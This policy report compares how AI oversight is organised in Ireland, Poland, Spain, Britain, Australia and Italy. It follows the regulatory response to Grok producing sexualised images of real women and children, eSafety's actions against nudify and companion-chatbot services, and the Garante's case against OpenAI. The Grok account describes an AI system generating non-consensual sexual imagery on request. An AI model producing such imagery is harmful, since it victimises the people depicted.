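
Ireland, by contrast, named 13 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities in September 2025. At the same time it announced a National AI Office, due by August 2026. The office will coordinate the 13, deal with the EU on their behalf, run a sandbox, and supply technical expertise to the other authorities, but it will not have market surveillance powers of its own.

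In principle, this addresses the Polish ministry's main worry. The 13 bodies do not each have to hire a full AI team, and the specialists work together and can learn from one another. The financial regulator still deals with banks, and the health regulator with medical products.

When 13 bodies can ask one office for help, a regulator that has to wait may go ahead without advice or drop the case. If the regulators stopped asking, a coordinator without enforcement powers would also lose its technical staff, who would have less and less to do. Poland's commission would not face this risk, because every case would come to it, whether or not it was ready.

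Spain combines features of both countries' designs. Its AI agency has enforcement powers and helps coordinate AI oversight, while the data protection agency and the central bank remain responsible for their own fields. The agency had about 30 staff, less than half the number planned for Poland's unit, but it did not have to cover every field. Spain's experience also shows that a government can set up a new body quickly if it starts before it has to.

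### What the first years can reveal

The European comparison shows that negotiating the design of a central authority is slow and difficult. Poland's draft had not reached parliament by late February 2026, about six months after the deadline for naming an authority. Other countries were late too, and eight had no public proposal for any design. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, it cited the slow naming of authorities as one of the problems.

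The comparison cannot yet show which design makes better decisions. The AI Office has started work and some transparency rules already apply, but the rules on high-risk systems, which will test national authorities hardest, do not take effect until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, an authority can publish guidance, hire people and answer questions, but this work does not show whether it would spot a dangerous product. Króliński calls Poland's choice a gamble whose result will become clear only when enforcement starts.

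Even then, a simple ranking of countries could mislead, because they did not choose their designs at random. Poland chose a single authority because it was short of specialists, so if its enforcement turns out weaker than France's, the shortage may be to blame and the design may have helped. The results will also have no bearing on who should oversee frontier models, because every member state has left that to the AI Office. A poor record for KRiBSI would be a reason to doubt a single regulator for all AI, but it would give the British government very little evidence about a regulator confined to the companies that build the most capable models.

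The EU allows a test that a single country cannot run. The same recruitment tool may be on sale in Warsaw and Dublin under the same law. From 2028, a researcher could follow complaints about it in both cities and record how long each authority took, whether it tested the tool or relied on the company's documents, and whether both found the same fault. Court rulings will add evidence when companies appeal. We could learn more about pooled and scattered expertise from a few dozen such cases than from staff counts.

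## Jurisdictional gaps: how regulators handled the Grok image scandal

A regulator needs legal authority over an AI product as well as engineers who can examine it. Defenders of the existing regulators argue that their combined remits cover most of what AI can do, and that Parliament can close any gaps. Supporters of a single regulator expect some harms to fall outside every remit and remain unregulated. The scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok tested both predictions, because several authorities had to deal with it in the same few weeks.

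### The first responses

Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is available as a standalone service and on X, Musk's social network, where it has its own account. In late 2025 and early 2026, users gave it ordinary photographs of women and children and told it to undress them or put them in sexual poses, and it did. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

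Regulators responded within days. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, the ICO contacted X and xAI on 7 January, and eSafety wrote to X on 8 January. Ofcom also emailed eSafety to ask what it knew about xAI's safeguards and whether X was removing the images quickly. Ofcom needed an answer that day because it had to decide its next step on the Monday. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, replied that the two regulators should compare notes. eSafety (2026) later released the exchange under freedom of information law.

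Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day, according to Rintoul in *Australia's internet regulator launches second probe into X*. On 15 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. xAI also began limiting its image tools to paying customers, who could still misuse them. No regulator had made a finding by then. X may have been worried about investigations, blocking or bad publicity, but the timing does not show which mattered most.

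The formal cases have moved much more slowly.

| Authority | Law | Subject of the case | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | X, over illegal images on its platform | Opened 12 January; no provisional decision by 14 October |
| eSafety | Australian online safety law | X, over hosting abuse material; Grok, over generating it | Both investigations under way in mid-January |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | X, over the risks of adding Grok to its platform | Opened 26 January; undecided on 3 December |
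| ICO | UK data protection law | X and xAI, over the use of people's data | Opened 3 February; under way in late March |
| French prosecutors | Criminal law | X, including allegations about Grok | Existing investigation widened in January; under way in March |

### One chatbot, two legal positions

Andrew Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February that Ofcom must check two things before it can act under the Online Safety Act. It first checks whether the company runs one of the three types of service the Act covers (content-sharing platforms, search services and pornography services). If so, it checks whether the harm is one the Act lists, such as illegal content or certain legal content that harms children. A company that runs none of the three services has no duties under the Act, however serious the harm.

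A day earlier, Ofcom (2026) had set out what this means for chatbots. The Act does not cover a chatbot that lets people talk only to the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornography. The Act covers other chatbots, but often for only part of what they do, as was the case with standalone Grok.

If a man asks Grok's account on X to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude, other people can see the result. The UK's Online Safety Act requires X to assess that risk, take proportionate steps to prevent it, and remove the picture quickly once it knows about it. If he makes the same request in standalone Grok, the Act's duties on illegal content do not apply, because nobody else sees the picture there and Grok has not searched the web to make it. The Act's remaining rule, on pornography, requires the provider to check users' ages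 so that children cannot see such pictures, but it does not protect the colleague.

Ofcom therefore announced that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by standalone Grok. It could still consider whether xAI's age checks were good enough. Parliament had designed the Act for places where people come across content, whereas an image generator makes content for one person on request. If the man later posted the picture on a social network, that network would have duties under the Act, but only after the picture had been made.

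The committee asked Breeze whether some AI harms fall outside every regulator's responsibility. He replied that none came to mind immediately, since the ICO and the EHRC work across the whole economy. He then described "edge cases", new AI products that may or may not fall within Ofcom's remit, some of which prove on investigation to be outside it.

The ICO's response supports his first answer. On the day Ofcom ruled out investigating how standalone Grok made the images, ICO (2026) announced investigations into both X and xAI. It would examine whether the companies had used people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had built safeguards into Grok's design. The ICO did not need to show that anyone had shared a picture. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *X marks the spot*, called the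 data protection route arguably the more straightforward of the two British routes.

But the ICO could fill the gap in Ofcom's remit only because the photographs showed real people. It can act only on personal data, so an abuse image of an invented child would be much harder for it to pursue. Its investigation also treats the harm mainly as a loss of control over personal data, which understates what happened to the women in the pictures.

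Ofcom's own case, against X, has produced one small result. Ofcom used its legal powers to gather documents and announced a behavioural audit, in which its researchers would study X and Grok using accounts and devices it controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography without proof of age. X fixed this at once, but the fault had little to do with Grok. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making a finding, and concentrated on illegal content.

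### Australia's duty to prevent the image

eSafety ran two investigations. One concerned X's hosting of child sexual abuse material and went back to October 2025, before the scandal. The other, which it opened in mid-January, used an Australian standard that applies to generative AI services themselves. Inman Grant explained that services in the standard's high-impact category must detect, deter, disrupt and prevent the generation of child sexual abuse material.

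The British duties depend on who can see a picture, but this Australian duty applies when someone tries to make one, so it covers a standalone generator even if its users never share anything. The standard was already in force, so eSafety did not have to wait for a new law or work out whether a chatbot resembled a social network.

However, the duty Inman Grant described concerned children. For images of adults, she said, eSafety was having the content removed. eSafety can issue removal notices for such images, but a notice helps only after a victim has found the picture. If Grok undressed an Australian woman in a picture, eSafety would try to have it taken down, which Ofcom could not do for a British woman. But the Australian woman did not have the same protection as a child against the picture being created.

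The Australian law also leaves room to argue about which category a service belongs to. X has gone to court over eSafety's older investigation, arguing that the regulator applied the wrong rules and that a different industry code covers its service. Such disputes can delay a case for a long time. Still, the dispute is about which duties X has, whereas Britain's Online Safety Act gave xAI no duty to stop its standalone service from creating illegal images.

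### One case in Brussels and another in Paris

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed Grok's risks and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). These duties apply to X, and Grok's developer comes into the case through its connection to the platform.

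The Commission had already sent X questions about Grok in September 2025, including some about antisemitic posts, according to a Commission statement that IT-Online reproduced. Yet Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. After studying how X and Grok fit together, she concluded that X should have included every version of the chatbot, either as part of its own service or as a related system. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave such products out of their reports, but if it doesn't, the EU will have a gap much like Britain's.

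Once the European Commission opens a formal case, national regulators in the EU lose their powers under the Digital Services Act over the same suspected breaches, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. Ireland's media regulator, which had been working with the Commission in January, could therefore no longer bring its own case over those breaches. The rule does not affect data protection law, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X's European company under that law, could still act alongside the European Commission.

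French prosecutors were already investigating X and widened the investigation to include the allegations about Grok, according to Digital Look's *UK data watchdog quizzes Elon Musk's X over Grok AI*. By March, *Le Monde* was reporting that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value (cited in Vergnolle). A regulator checking a company's risk assessments would be unlikely to investigate its owner's motives.

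### How long the law took to catch up

In Britain the criminal law changed first. It was already an offence to share an intimate image of someone without consent, or to possess a sexual image of a child, including a computer-generated one. On 6 February it also became an offence to create a non-consensual intimate image or ask for one. SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026) attributes the change to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so Parliament had legislated on this before the scandal began. But the new offence is aimed at the person who makes the request, and it did not give Ofcom any power over the company that supplies the tool.

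That gap remains open. According to Ofcom's February statement, the technology secretary told MPs on 3 December 2025 that the government would look at how chatbots should be regulated, so ministers knew about the problem several weeks before the scandal. Parliament then gave them powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which they had not used by mid-October. The consultation on closing the gap in the Online Safety Act opened only this December, a year after a minister first raised the matter with MPs.

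The DRCF, the regulators' coordinating body, does not seem to have been the first to notice the gap. In its February announcement, the ICO described the DRCF as the place where it and Ofcom work on matters "where data protection and content regulation intersect". That helps with a product that two members both regulate, but it gives nobody the task of looking for products that fall outside a member's remit. The AI minister told MPs that he had never seen a review of regulatory gaps, which also suggests that nobody had this task. Even so, a coordinator with a duty to find gaps would have told ministers something they already knew, and the longer delay came after they knew it.

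In May, EU negotiators agreed a package of amendments to the AI Act that included a new ban on "nudification" systems. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the ban covers systems sold for the purpose of making non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. The second part matters most for a general tool like Grok, whose developer can say it never intended it to be used that way. The amendments took effect on 27 July, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* notes that they included a grace period, and the ban has applied only since 2 December, about eleven months after the scandal.

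On the ban's first day, Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most of the biggest nudifier sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries. One day is too short to judge the ban, but enforcement falls mainly to national authorities, and most governments were late in naming theirs. Vergnolle doubts that more law was the right answer when the EU had yet to enforce the law it had. The Digital Services Act already applied to Grok on X, and adding a rule does not speed up an investigation already under way.

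### Several chances to act

Defenders of overlapping regulators argue that a second regulator, like a backup safety device, can stop a harm when the first one fails. If three regulators each have a 50% chance of stopping a harm and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail only one time in eight.

Some of the gaps in regulators' powers over Grok did not overlap, so one regulator could act where another could not. Ofcom could not investigate how standalone Grok made images, but the ICO could, because data protection law does not depend on the type of service. eSafety had a duty to enforce at the point of generation, and French prosecutors could ask about intent. If any of these bodies had been the only regulator, no other would have been able to cover the gaps in its powers.

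Overlap also helps when a regulator comes under political pressure. Vergnolle reports that the US administration is pressing European regulators to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act. If the Commission scaled back enforcement, the British, Australian and French cases could continue, as could any case under European data protection law.

The benefits can cross borders. Ofcom has no power over legal disinformation aimed at adults, but Breeze told the committee that some companies act on it in response to European law. Asked about French law enforcement's action that week against a social media company, he described online safety as a "community effort", in which different authorities use different powers.

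However, several regulators can fail for the same reason. Every regulator in the table needs evidence from the same few companies, and most must let those companies respond before deciding. The remits also overlapped less than the number of cases suggests. In Britain two regulators investigated X, and both considered privacy, since Ofcom's case includes whether X took its users' privacy rights into account. Only one investigated how xAI, whose model generated the images, had built its safeguards.

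### Nobody to turn to

A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself mostly wants it gone, but she has to work out which organisation handles which part of her problem, however good each may be at its job. In February, Ofcom advised people to report harmful content to the platform. It sent people who had seen child sexual abuse material to the Internet Watch Foundation, under-18s worried about pictures of themselves to Report Remove, and adults to the Revenge Porn Helpline. The ICO takes complaints about personal data, and the police deal with the crime.

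This is a fair criticism of the British arrangement, but it doesn't specifically support a single AI regulator. An Australian woman can report the picture to eSafety, which can order its removal and investigate the company. Because eSafety regulates online safety generally, she would not need to know whether the man had used AI.

A single place to complain is also a poor way to detect a problem. eSafety stated on 9 January that reports about Grok had risen from almost none to "several" in a couple of weeks, while people were making thousands of images around the world. Many victims would not have known that a picture existed, and small children could not have reported one. Researchers and journalists measured the scale by looking at what Grok was posting, and a regulator with technical staff could have done the same.

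### What a single AI regulator would have changed

An authority over all AI would have improved on the position in Britain. It would have had jurisdiction over xAI from the first day, regardless of whether Grok was a search service or whether anyone else could see the picture. It could have examined the model's training, the safeguards and both versions of the product in one investigation, and its staff would have been responsible for the whole response.

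A regulator with the power to approve Grok before release might have prevented the scandal. An official could have found the fault in a minute by uploading a photograph of a willing colleague and asking Grok to undress her. Vergnolle argues that xAI chose to remove guardrails or never build them, in pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. The regulator could not have relied on such a company to classify its own product, and would also have had to check later updates.

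A single regulator would probably not have reached a final decision much sooner. The Commission is the closest test, because it alone runs the EU's case under the Digital Services Act and it can impose fines. After more than ten months it had made no decision about Grok, much like Ofcom. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, over advertising transparency and other matters, about two years after opening that investigation. Any regulator, including a single AI regulator, needs time to gather evidence and hear the company's reply.

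A single AI regulator would not have replaced Ofcom either. Much of the damage came from the pictures spreading on X, and Ofcom regulates how social networks handle illegal content, whether a person or a machine made it. The AI regulator and Ofcom would still have had to share the case with the ICO.

A regulator confined to frontier models might have done nothing about the Grok images. Its job would be to check whether the most capable models could help with weapons or cyberattacks or escape human control. Removing clothes from a photograph does not take such a model, and smaller nudifier services do it too. Britain could have covered both Grok and those services by giving Ofcom an enforcement duty like the one eSafety already had and extending it to images of adults.

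## eSafety's record of enforcement against AI services

The third point of disagreement is enforcement, which has been slow in the Grok cases. Australia's eSafety Commissioner is a useful test because the government created the office in 2015 to protect children online, years before chatbots became popular. eSafety has since regulated AI by applying online safety law to it and by having AI written into new rules.

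### Removal notices, transparency notices and codes

eSafety's simplest power deals with one picture or post at a time. If an Australian finds a fake nude of herself online, eSafety can order the site to take it down. In practice it has often asked before ordering. eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), a collection of briefs for budget hearings in May, records 1,214 informal alerts to Meta and 78 to X over the two years to June 2025. Meta removed some or all of the material in 81% of cases and X in 66%.

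Informal requests are becoming less useful. In February 2026 the Full Federal Court upheld a tribunal's finding that it could review one of these requests much as it would a formal decision. eSafety now tells platforms that any action they take in response is voluntary, and it has noticed more of them waiting for a formal notice. Formal notices can also fail. In April 2024 eSafety took X to court for allegedly ignoring an order to remove violent material, but later dropped the case, according to eSafety's list of its legal proceedings. Removing a fake picture also does not stop the program that made it from making another in seconds.

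The second power is the transparency notice. Since early 2022 the government has had a list of Basic Online Safety Expectations, such as taking reasonable steps to keep users safe. Companies face no penalty for falling short of them, but they do for failing to answer eSafety's questions about them. By spring 2026 eSafety had sent 27 one-off notices and eight that require a report every six months for two years. It publishes summaries of the answers, hoping that embarrassment will push companies to meet the Expectations. In its own briefing, eSafety says the Expectations "are about transparency rather than enforcement".

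Mandatory codes and standards go further, because they tell companies what to do. eSafety asks industry bodies to draft a code for their sector and registers it if it gives enough protection. Otherwise, eSafety can write a standard itself. The process is slow. eSafety asked for the first drafts in April 2022, registered five codes in June 2023 and brought its own standards for two other sectors into force on 22 December 2024. These first rules cover the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content.

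A second set, the Age-Restricted Material Codes, took effect for AI chatbots on 9 March 2026. The codes cover pornography and material about self-harm and disordered eating. A companion chatbot, which simulates a friend or partner, must either stop producing sexually explicit material or check that the user is an adult. It must also point users to crisis support, and its provider must test it regularly and document the results.

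When eSafety sent notices to AI companies in October 2025, it warned of penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for failing to answer and up to A$49.5 million for breaching a direction under the codes. Australian law sets these maximums in penalty units, and the value of a unit rose from A$330 to A$364 in July 2026, according to CBD, the federal energy disclosure scheme for commercial buildings. For conduct after that increase, the maximums are A$910,000 a day and A$54.6 million.

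eSafety cannot simply collect this money. It can send an infringement notice, which demands a fixed sum that the company may pay to close the matter. If the company doesn't pay, eSafety has to sue in the Federal Court, prove the breach and persuade a judge to set a penalty. Under the codes it usually begins with a direction to comply, which gives the company a last chance to fix the problem.

### Nudify services and model hosting

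eSafety's quickest result came from three popular "nudify" services, which pupils had used to make sexual images of children at Australian schools. After eSafety took action in late 2025, all three withdrew from Australia. They did not stay away for long. By May 2026 they had relaunched under a new owner with mandatory age checks, according to a news release from eSafety (2026).

The relaunch helped children who might have used the services. It did much less for the women whose photographs adults upload because, as in the Grok case, eSafety had no rule to stop adults from making fake nudes of them.

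eSafety also dealt with a company further up the supply chain. Hugging Face changed its terms in late 2025 after eSafety raised the misuse of some models on its site to make child sexual abuse material. People who upload models now have to take steps to reduce that risk. This is unusual for an online safety regulator, since Ofcom told MPs that it had no powers over the development of models. It can also do more than closing a single app, because many small services can run on one published model. But Hugging Face has to police the new terms itself.

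In May 2026 eSafety issued its first direction under the Age-Restricted Material Codes, to another nudify service. The provider is based in Argentina, and its site had nearly 40,000 visits a month from Australia. eSafety had written to the company soon after the codes began and received no reply, so it gave the company 14 days to add protections. If the company ignored the direction, eSafety could seek a penalty in court or order search engines to stop listing the site.

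The order to search engines is probably a more useful threat than a fine against a company like this. A provider in Argentina with no Australian office may never pay a fine, but it needs customers to find it, and Google has an Australian business to protect. eSafety chose not to name the service, to avoid advertising it, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the direction worked.

### What four AI companion companies admitted

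On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent transparency notices to the companies behind the AI companions Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. Character.AI alone reportedly had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia. eSafety published what it learned on 24 March 2026.

The answers showed that none of the four had robust age checks, and most relied on users to state their own age. When Chai, Chub AI and Nomi detected talk of self-harm, they did not send users to crisis support. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, and neither had tested all its models for ways people could misuse them. Chai and Nomi did not report attempts to create child sexual abuse material to the authorities.

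In the same month, eSafety released a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, which found that 8% had used an AI companion. eSafety estimated that about 200,000 children had done so.

All four companies changed something:

| Company | Change |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | Age checks for Australian users from early 2026; no chat function for under-18s |
| Chai | Free chat with companions restricted; users have to pay a subscription |
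| Nomi | A promise of further age checks |
| Chub AI | Withdrew from Australia |

eSafety presented these changes as positive results of the notices, and they may be, but its record leaves room for doubt. Its budget briefs date Chub AI's withdrawal to 1 October 2025, about two weeks before the formal notices, though eSafety was already in contact with the company. The codes due in March 2026 would have required age checks or a ban on explicit material in any case, and a sensible company might have been preparing for them. A subscription is also a weak age check, since a teenager may have a bank card. Character.AI made the most substantial changes, and Digital Policy Alert's *Australia* (2026) adds that the company reported a tool for analysing the mood of conversations, among changes it had made or intended to make.

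The notices still produced information that nobody outside the companies had. Without them, a parent choosing a chatbot could not have found out that its provider employed no moderators. Courts could also use the findings, as could public bodies elsewhere.

The method has two limits. First, eSafety relied on the companies' own accounts. In November 2026 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, argued that company assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work, and that regulators need the technical skill and powers to examine AI systems themselves (Telecompaper, *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*). Second, eSafety's capacity is limited. Its prepared answer on why it had not sent the same questions to ChatGPT and Grok was that about four companies at a time is appropriate, because a larger group delays the review.

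eSafety had already included questions about what Grok did to prevent terrorist material in a March 2024 notice to X. X challenged the notice, and a tribunal found that eSafety may ask questions but must frame them by reference to the Expectations. The tribunal sent the decision back to eSafety.

### One notice to X, 2023 to 2026

The best evidence on how long enforcement takes against an unwilling company comes from an earlier notice, unrelated to AI, in which eSafety asked Twitter how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. The table traces the dispute, based on the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026) and eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*.

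| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2023 | eSafety sends Twitter 31 questions, due on 29 March |
| 15 March 2023 | Twitter merges into X Corp |
| 29 March 2023 | X sends an incomplete report |
| 5 May 2023 | X fills the gaps that eSafety has pointed out |
| October 2023 | eSafety demands A$610,500; X does not pay, and challenges the notice in court |
| December 2023 | eSafety sues for a penalty, but its case has to wait for X's challenge |
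| October 2024 | The Federal Court rules against X |
| July 2025 | The Full Federal Court dismisses X's appeal |
| 21 May 2026 | The court orders X to pay A$650,000, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs, as both sides had agreed |

X mainly argued that it did not have to answer a notice addressed to Twitter, a company that had ceased to exist in the merger. Two courts rejected this argument. The case ended when X admitted the breach, three years and three months after eSafety asked its questions.

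eSafety got most of what it wanted much sooner. X supplied the missing answers 37 days after the deadline, and the next three years were about whether it should pay for being late. That is a better result than the length of the case suggests, because the purpose of a transparency notice is to get information. But a company that refused to answer at all could have kept eSafety waiting while the courts decided whether the notice was valid.

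The final penalty was only A$39,500 more than the sum X had refused to pay in 2023. Justice Wheelahan said a penalty near the maximum was needed so that it would not be "simply a cost of doing business", but the judge accepted both sides' agreement that the maximum for the whole breach was A$687,500. Had the court multiplied that by 37 days, the maximum would have been about A$25 million. Nobody argued the point, so a later court might count differently. eSafety seems to have done so when it demanded A$957,780 from the messaging service Telegram for answering another notice 160 days late. Telegram didn't pay either. It claimed that eSafety had written to the wrong company in the group, and then abandoned its challenge.

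A single AI regulator would have faced nearly all the same obstacles. The disputes were about a merger, the company's liability and the size of a fine, and better AI expertise would not have settled any of them faster. A regulator can avoid some of this delay if its law makes clear that duties pass to a successor company, or lets it restrict market access before the courts have finished. Parliament could make either change for eSafety as easily as for a new body.

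### Arguing over categories

Australian law sorts online services into types, and different rules apply to each. X is a social media service, but people can also send private messages on it. eSafety had drafted its messaging standard to override the social media code for services that did both. According to an internal email from May 2024, this would stop companies "forum shopping", or choosing the rules that suited them. X went to court, arguing that a service can belong to only one type.

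On 12 August 2026 Justice Raper ruled for X, declaring that the messaging standard did not apply to it (the Federal Court of Australia's *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2026)). The standard remains in force, as eSafety told Information Age, and X still has to follow the social media code. But eSafety had spent more than a year defending its decision to apply the messaging standard to X, and in that time nobody decided whether X was protecting children.

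The ruling could cause more trouble for AI services than for social networks. Companies now put chatbots inside messaging apps, games and search engines, and an update can turn a homework helper into a companion. Each case raises the question of which rules apply, and the company may have reason to dispute the answer.

The first large test of the standards against an unwilling company is under way. In July 2026 eSafety sued Telegram for allegedly failing to detect known terrorist videos, including the livestream of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material* (2026). By mid-November the case had only reached rulings on which names and documents to keep confidential, according to Carolino's *Federal Court grants pseudonym orders in eSafety case against Telegram* (2026). No court has yet imposed a penalty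 in the case, and the maximum is A$54.6 million.

### Where eSafety's remit stops

Online safety law deals with harmful material and how people treat one another online. In Australia, it would probably apply to the invented case of the girl in Leeds whose chatbot praised her for skipping lunch, because the codes cover disordered eating. Her father would then have one regulator to call.

eSafety has no authority over many other harms from AI, such as software that rejects women's job applications, a bank's automated refusal of a loan or a diagnostic tool that misses tumours. It is also not responsible for the use of personal data in training, or for a frontier model that could help someone break into a computer network. If the Australian government relied on eSafety to regulate AI, it would have good cover for chatbots and fake images but almost none for AI at work.

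eSafety's budget also limits its enforcement against AI services. Its total budget for 2026/27 is about A$70 million, which also pays for school programmes, grants and advice for older people. The total is due to fall to A$55 million by 2029/30 as fixed-term programmes end, although core funding stays at roughly A$47 million to A$48 million a year. More than A$12 million a year of that core funding is for enforcing Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which needs the same investigators and lawyers as AI enforcement.

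Litigation strains a budget of this size, and a company as large as X can afford to spend more on one case than eSafety recovers by winning it. eSafety overspent by A$5.6 million in 2024/25, which it attributed partly to the cost of several high-profile court cases. A separate A$782,000 fund for its legal and compliance work ran out in June 2026, a month before it sued Telegram. In its budget briefs, eSafety also admits to workload pressures in some teams.

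Since 2022, eSafety has worked on harms that cross into other fields through the Digital Platform Regulators Forum, whose other members are the privacy regulator (the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner), the competition and consumer regulator and the media regulator. The four exchange information, publish joint papers on subjects such as large language models, and respond together to government consultations. Like the DRCF, the forum has no powers of its own, and each regulator investigates under its own law.

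Age checks show why the regulators need to talk to each other. eSafety may require a companion chatbot to find out whether its users are adults, and the easiest way is to collect identity documents, which worries privacy regulators. The codes therefore require services to obey privacy law and to consider whether their checks are too intrusive. eSafety advises that a government document can't be the only option, and it does not expect companies to keep the personal information. If a chatbot company stored the documents and lost them, the privacy regulator would take the case. The consumer regulator might also have a case if the company had falsely advertised its service as safe for children.

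### The Digital Duty of Care

On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, where before they only had to respond to it. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the law covers games, apps and AI chatbots as well as social media, and that the Greens won a higher maximum penalty in return for their votes. The maximum is now 5% of a company's global revenue, instead of the A$109 million the government had proposed. A company earning A$20 billion a year could be fined up to A$1 billion, about 1,500 times what X paid.

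Several other parts of the legislation affect AI. Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026) explains that services must write a risk assessment every year. According to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*, members of the lower house added to the bill chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them in place of people. Children may still use chatbots, but services will have to protect them from that behaviour. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) also examined provisions for notices requiring the removal of fake nude material and the deletion of links. Parliament passed the new powers 14 months after ministers promised, in September 2025, to ban nudify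 services.

*Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that people harmed by a breach will be able to sue the company themselves. This lets victims act regardless of eSafety's budget or priorities, although few teenagers could afford to sue a large platform alone.

The law may also end some of the argument over categories. According to the law firm Mallesons (2026), the new duty in the September draft replaced the existing codes and standards, along with the Expectations. If the final Act works the same way, X would gain much less by proving that it is one type of service rather than another. But companies and courts will have to start again with new terms. Judges will eventually decide what "reasonable steps" and "foreseeable" mean, and a penalty of 5% of revenue gives companies a strong incentive to delay those rulings.

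The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador complained that it would burden American companies more than their competitors. The X case took over three years from notice to penalty, so a company that begins a similar case in 2027 could still be in court if a new government repeals the law.

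## What data protection authorities have achieved against AI companies

eSafety needed new codes and standards before it could tell AI companies how to design their products. Data protection authorities started earlier because they already had authority over the personal data in training material, and over the records that chatbots keep of what users type. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has covered such uses of personal data since 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. A company must have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that justifies the effect on the people concerned. It must also explain what it does with the data and keep it secure. Foreign companies have the same duties if they offer services to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour.

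Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the GDPR against OpenAI four months after ChatGPT appeared. The EU's AI Office received its enforcement powers over general-purpose models more than three years later.

### Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI suspended the service there and began to negotiate (PPC Land, 2026). On 11 April the Garante set out its demands. According to its own statement (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*), OpenAI had until 30 April to meet them, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

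In those few weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Given the timing, the ban almost certainly caused these changes. The Forum also says the European investigations helped persuade OpenAI to set up in Europe, which is less convincing because OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban.

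The order worked quickly partly because the GDPR lets an authority restrict the use of data while it is still investigating. X could delay paying eSafety's fine for years at little cost, but OpenAI went without its Italian users from the first day.

### The fine that a Rome court annulled

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned, and on 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It concluded that OpenAI had started training its models without identifying a legal basis, had told people too little about the use of their data, and had launched ChatGPT without a system for checking users' ages. It also faulted OpenAI for not reporting the March 2023 bug to it and not running a publicity campaign it had ordered. As an extra penalty, it ordered OpenAI to run six months of announcements in the Italian media.

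OpenAI gave ten reasons to annul the Garante's decision. On 18 March 2026 Rome's civil court accepted the first, that the Garante no longer had the authority to decide the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It annulled both the fine and the publicity campaign without examining the other nine.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles data across several EU countries answers to the lead authority in the country where it has its main or only establishment. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act against it. That changed on 15 February 2024, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. Italy's Garante, then three weeks into formal proceedings against OpenAI, sent Ireland the part of the case about continuing violations and kept the part about violations it considered finished.

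Judge Damiana Colla ruled that the Garante should have handed over everything. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision. The Garante argued that the opinion dealt only with continuing violations, because the Board had written that the problem "mainly" concerned those. Colla replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that if jurisdiction depended on whether a violation had ended, a court would have to examine the merits of a case before it could decide who had jurisdiction.

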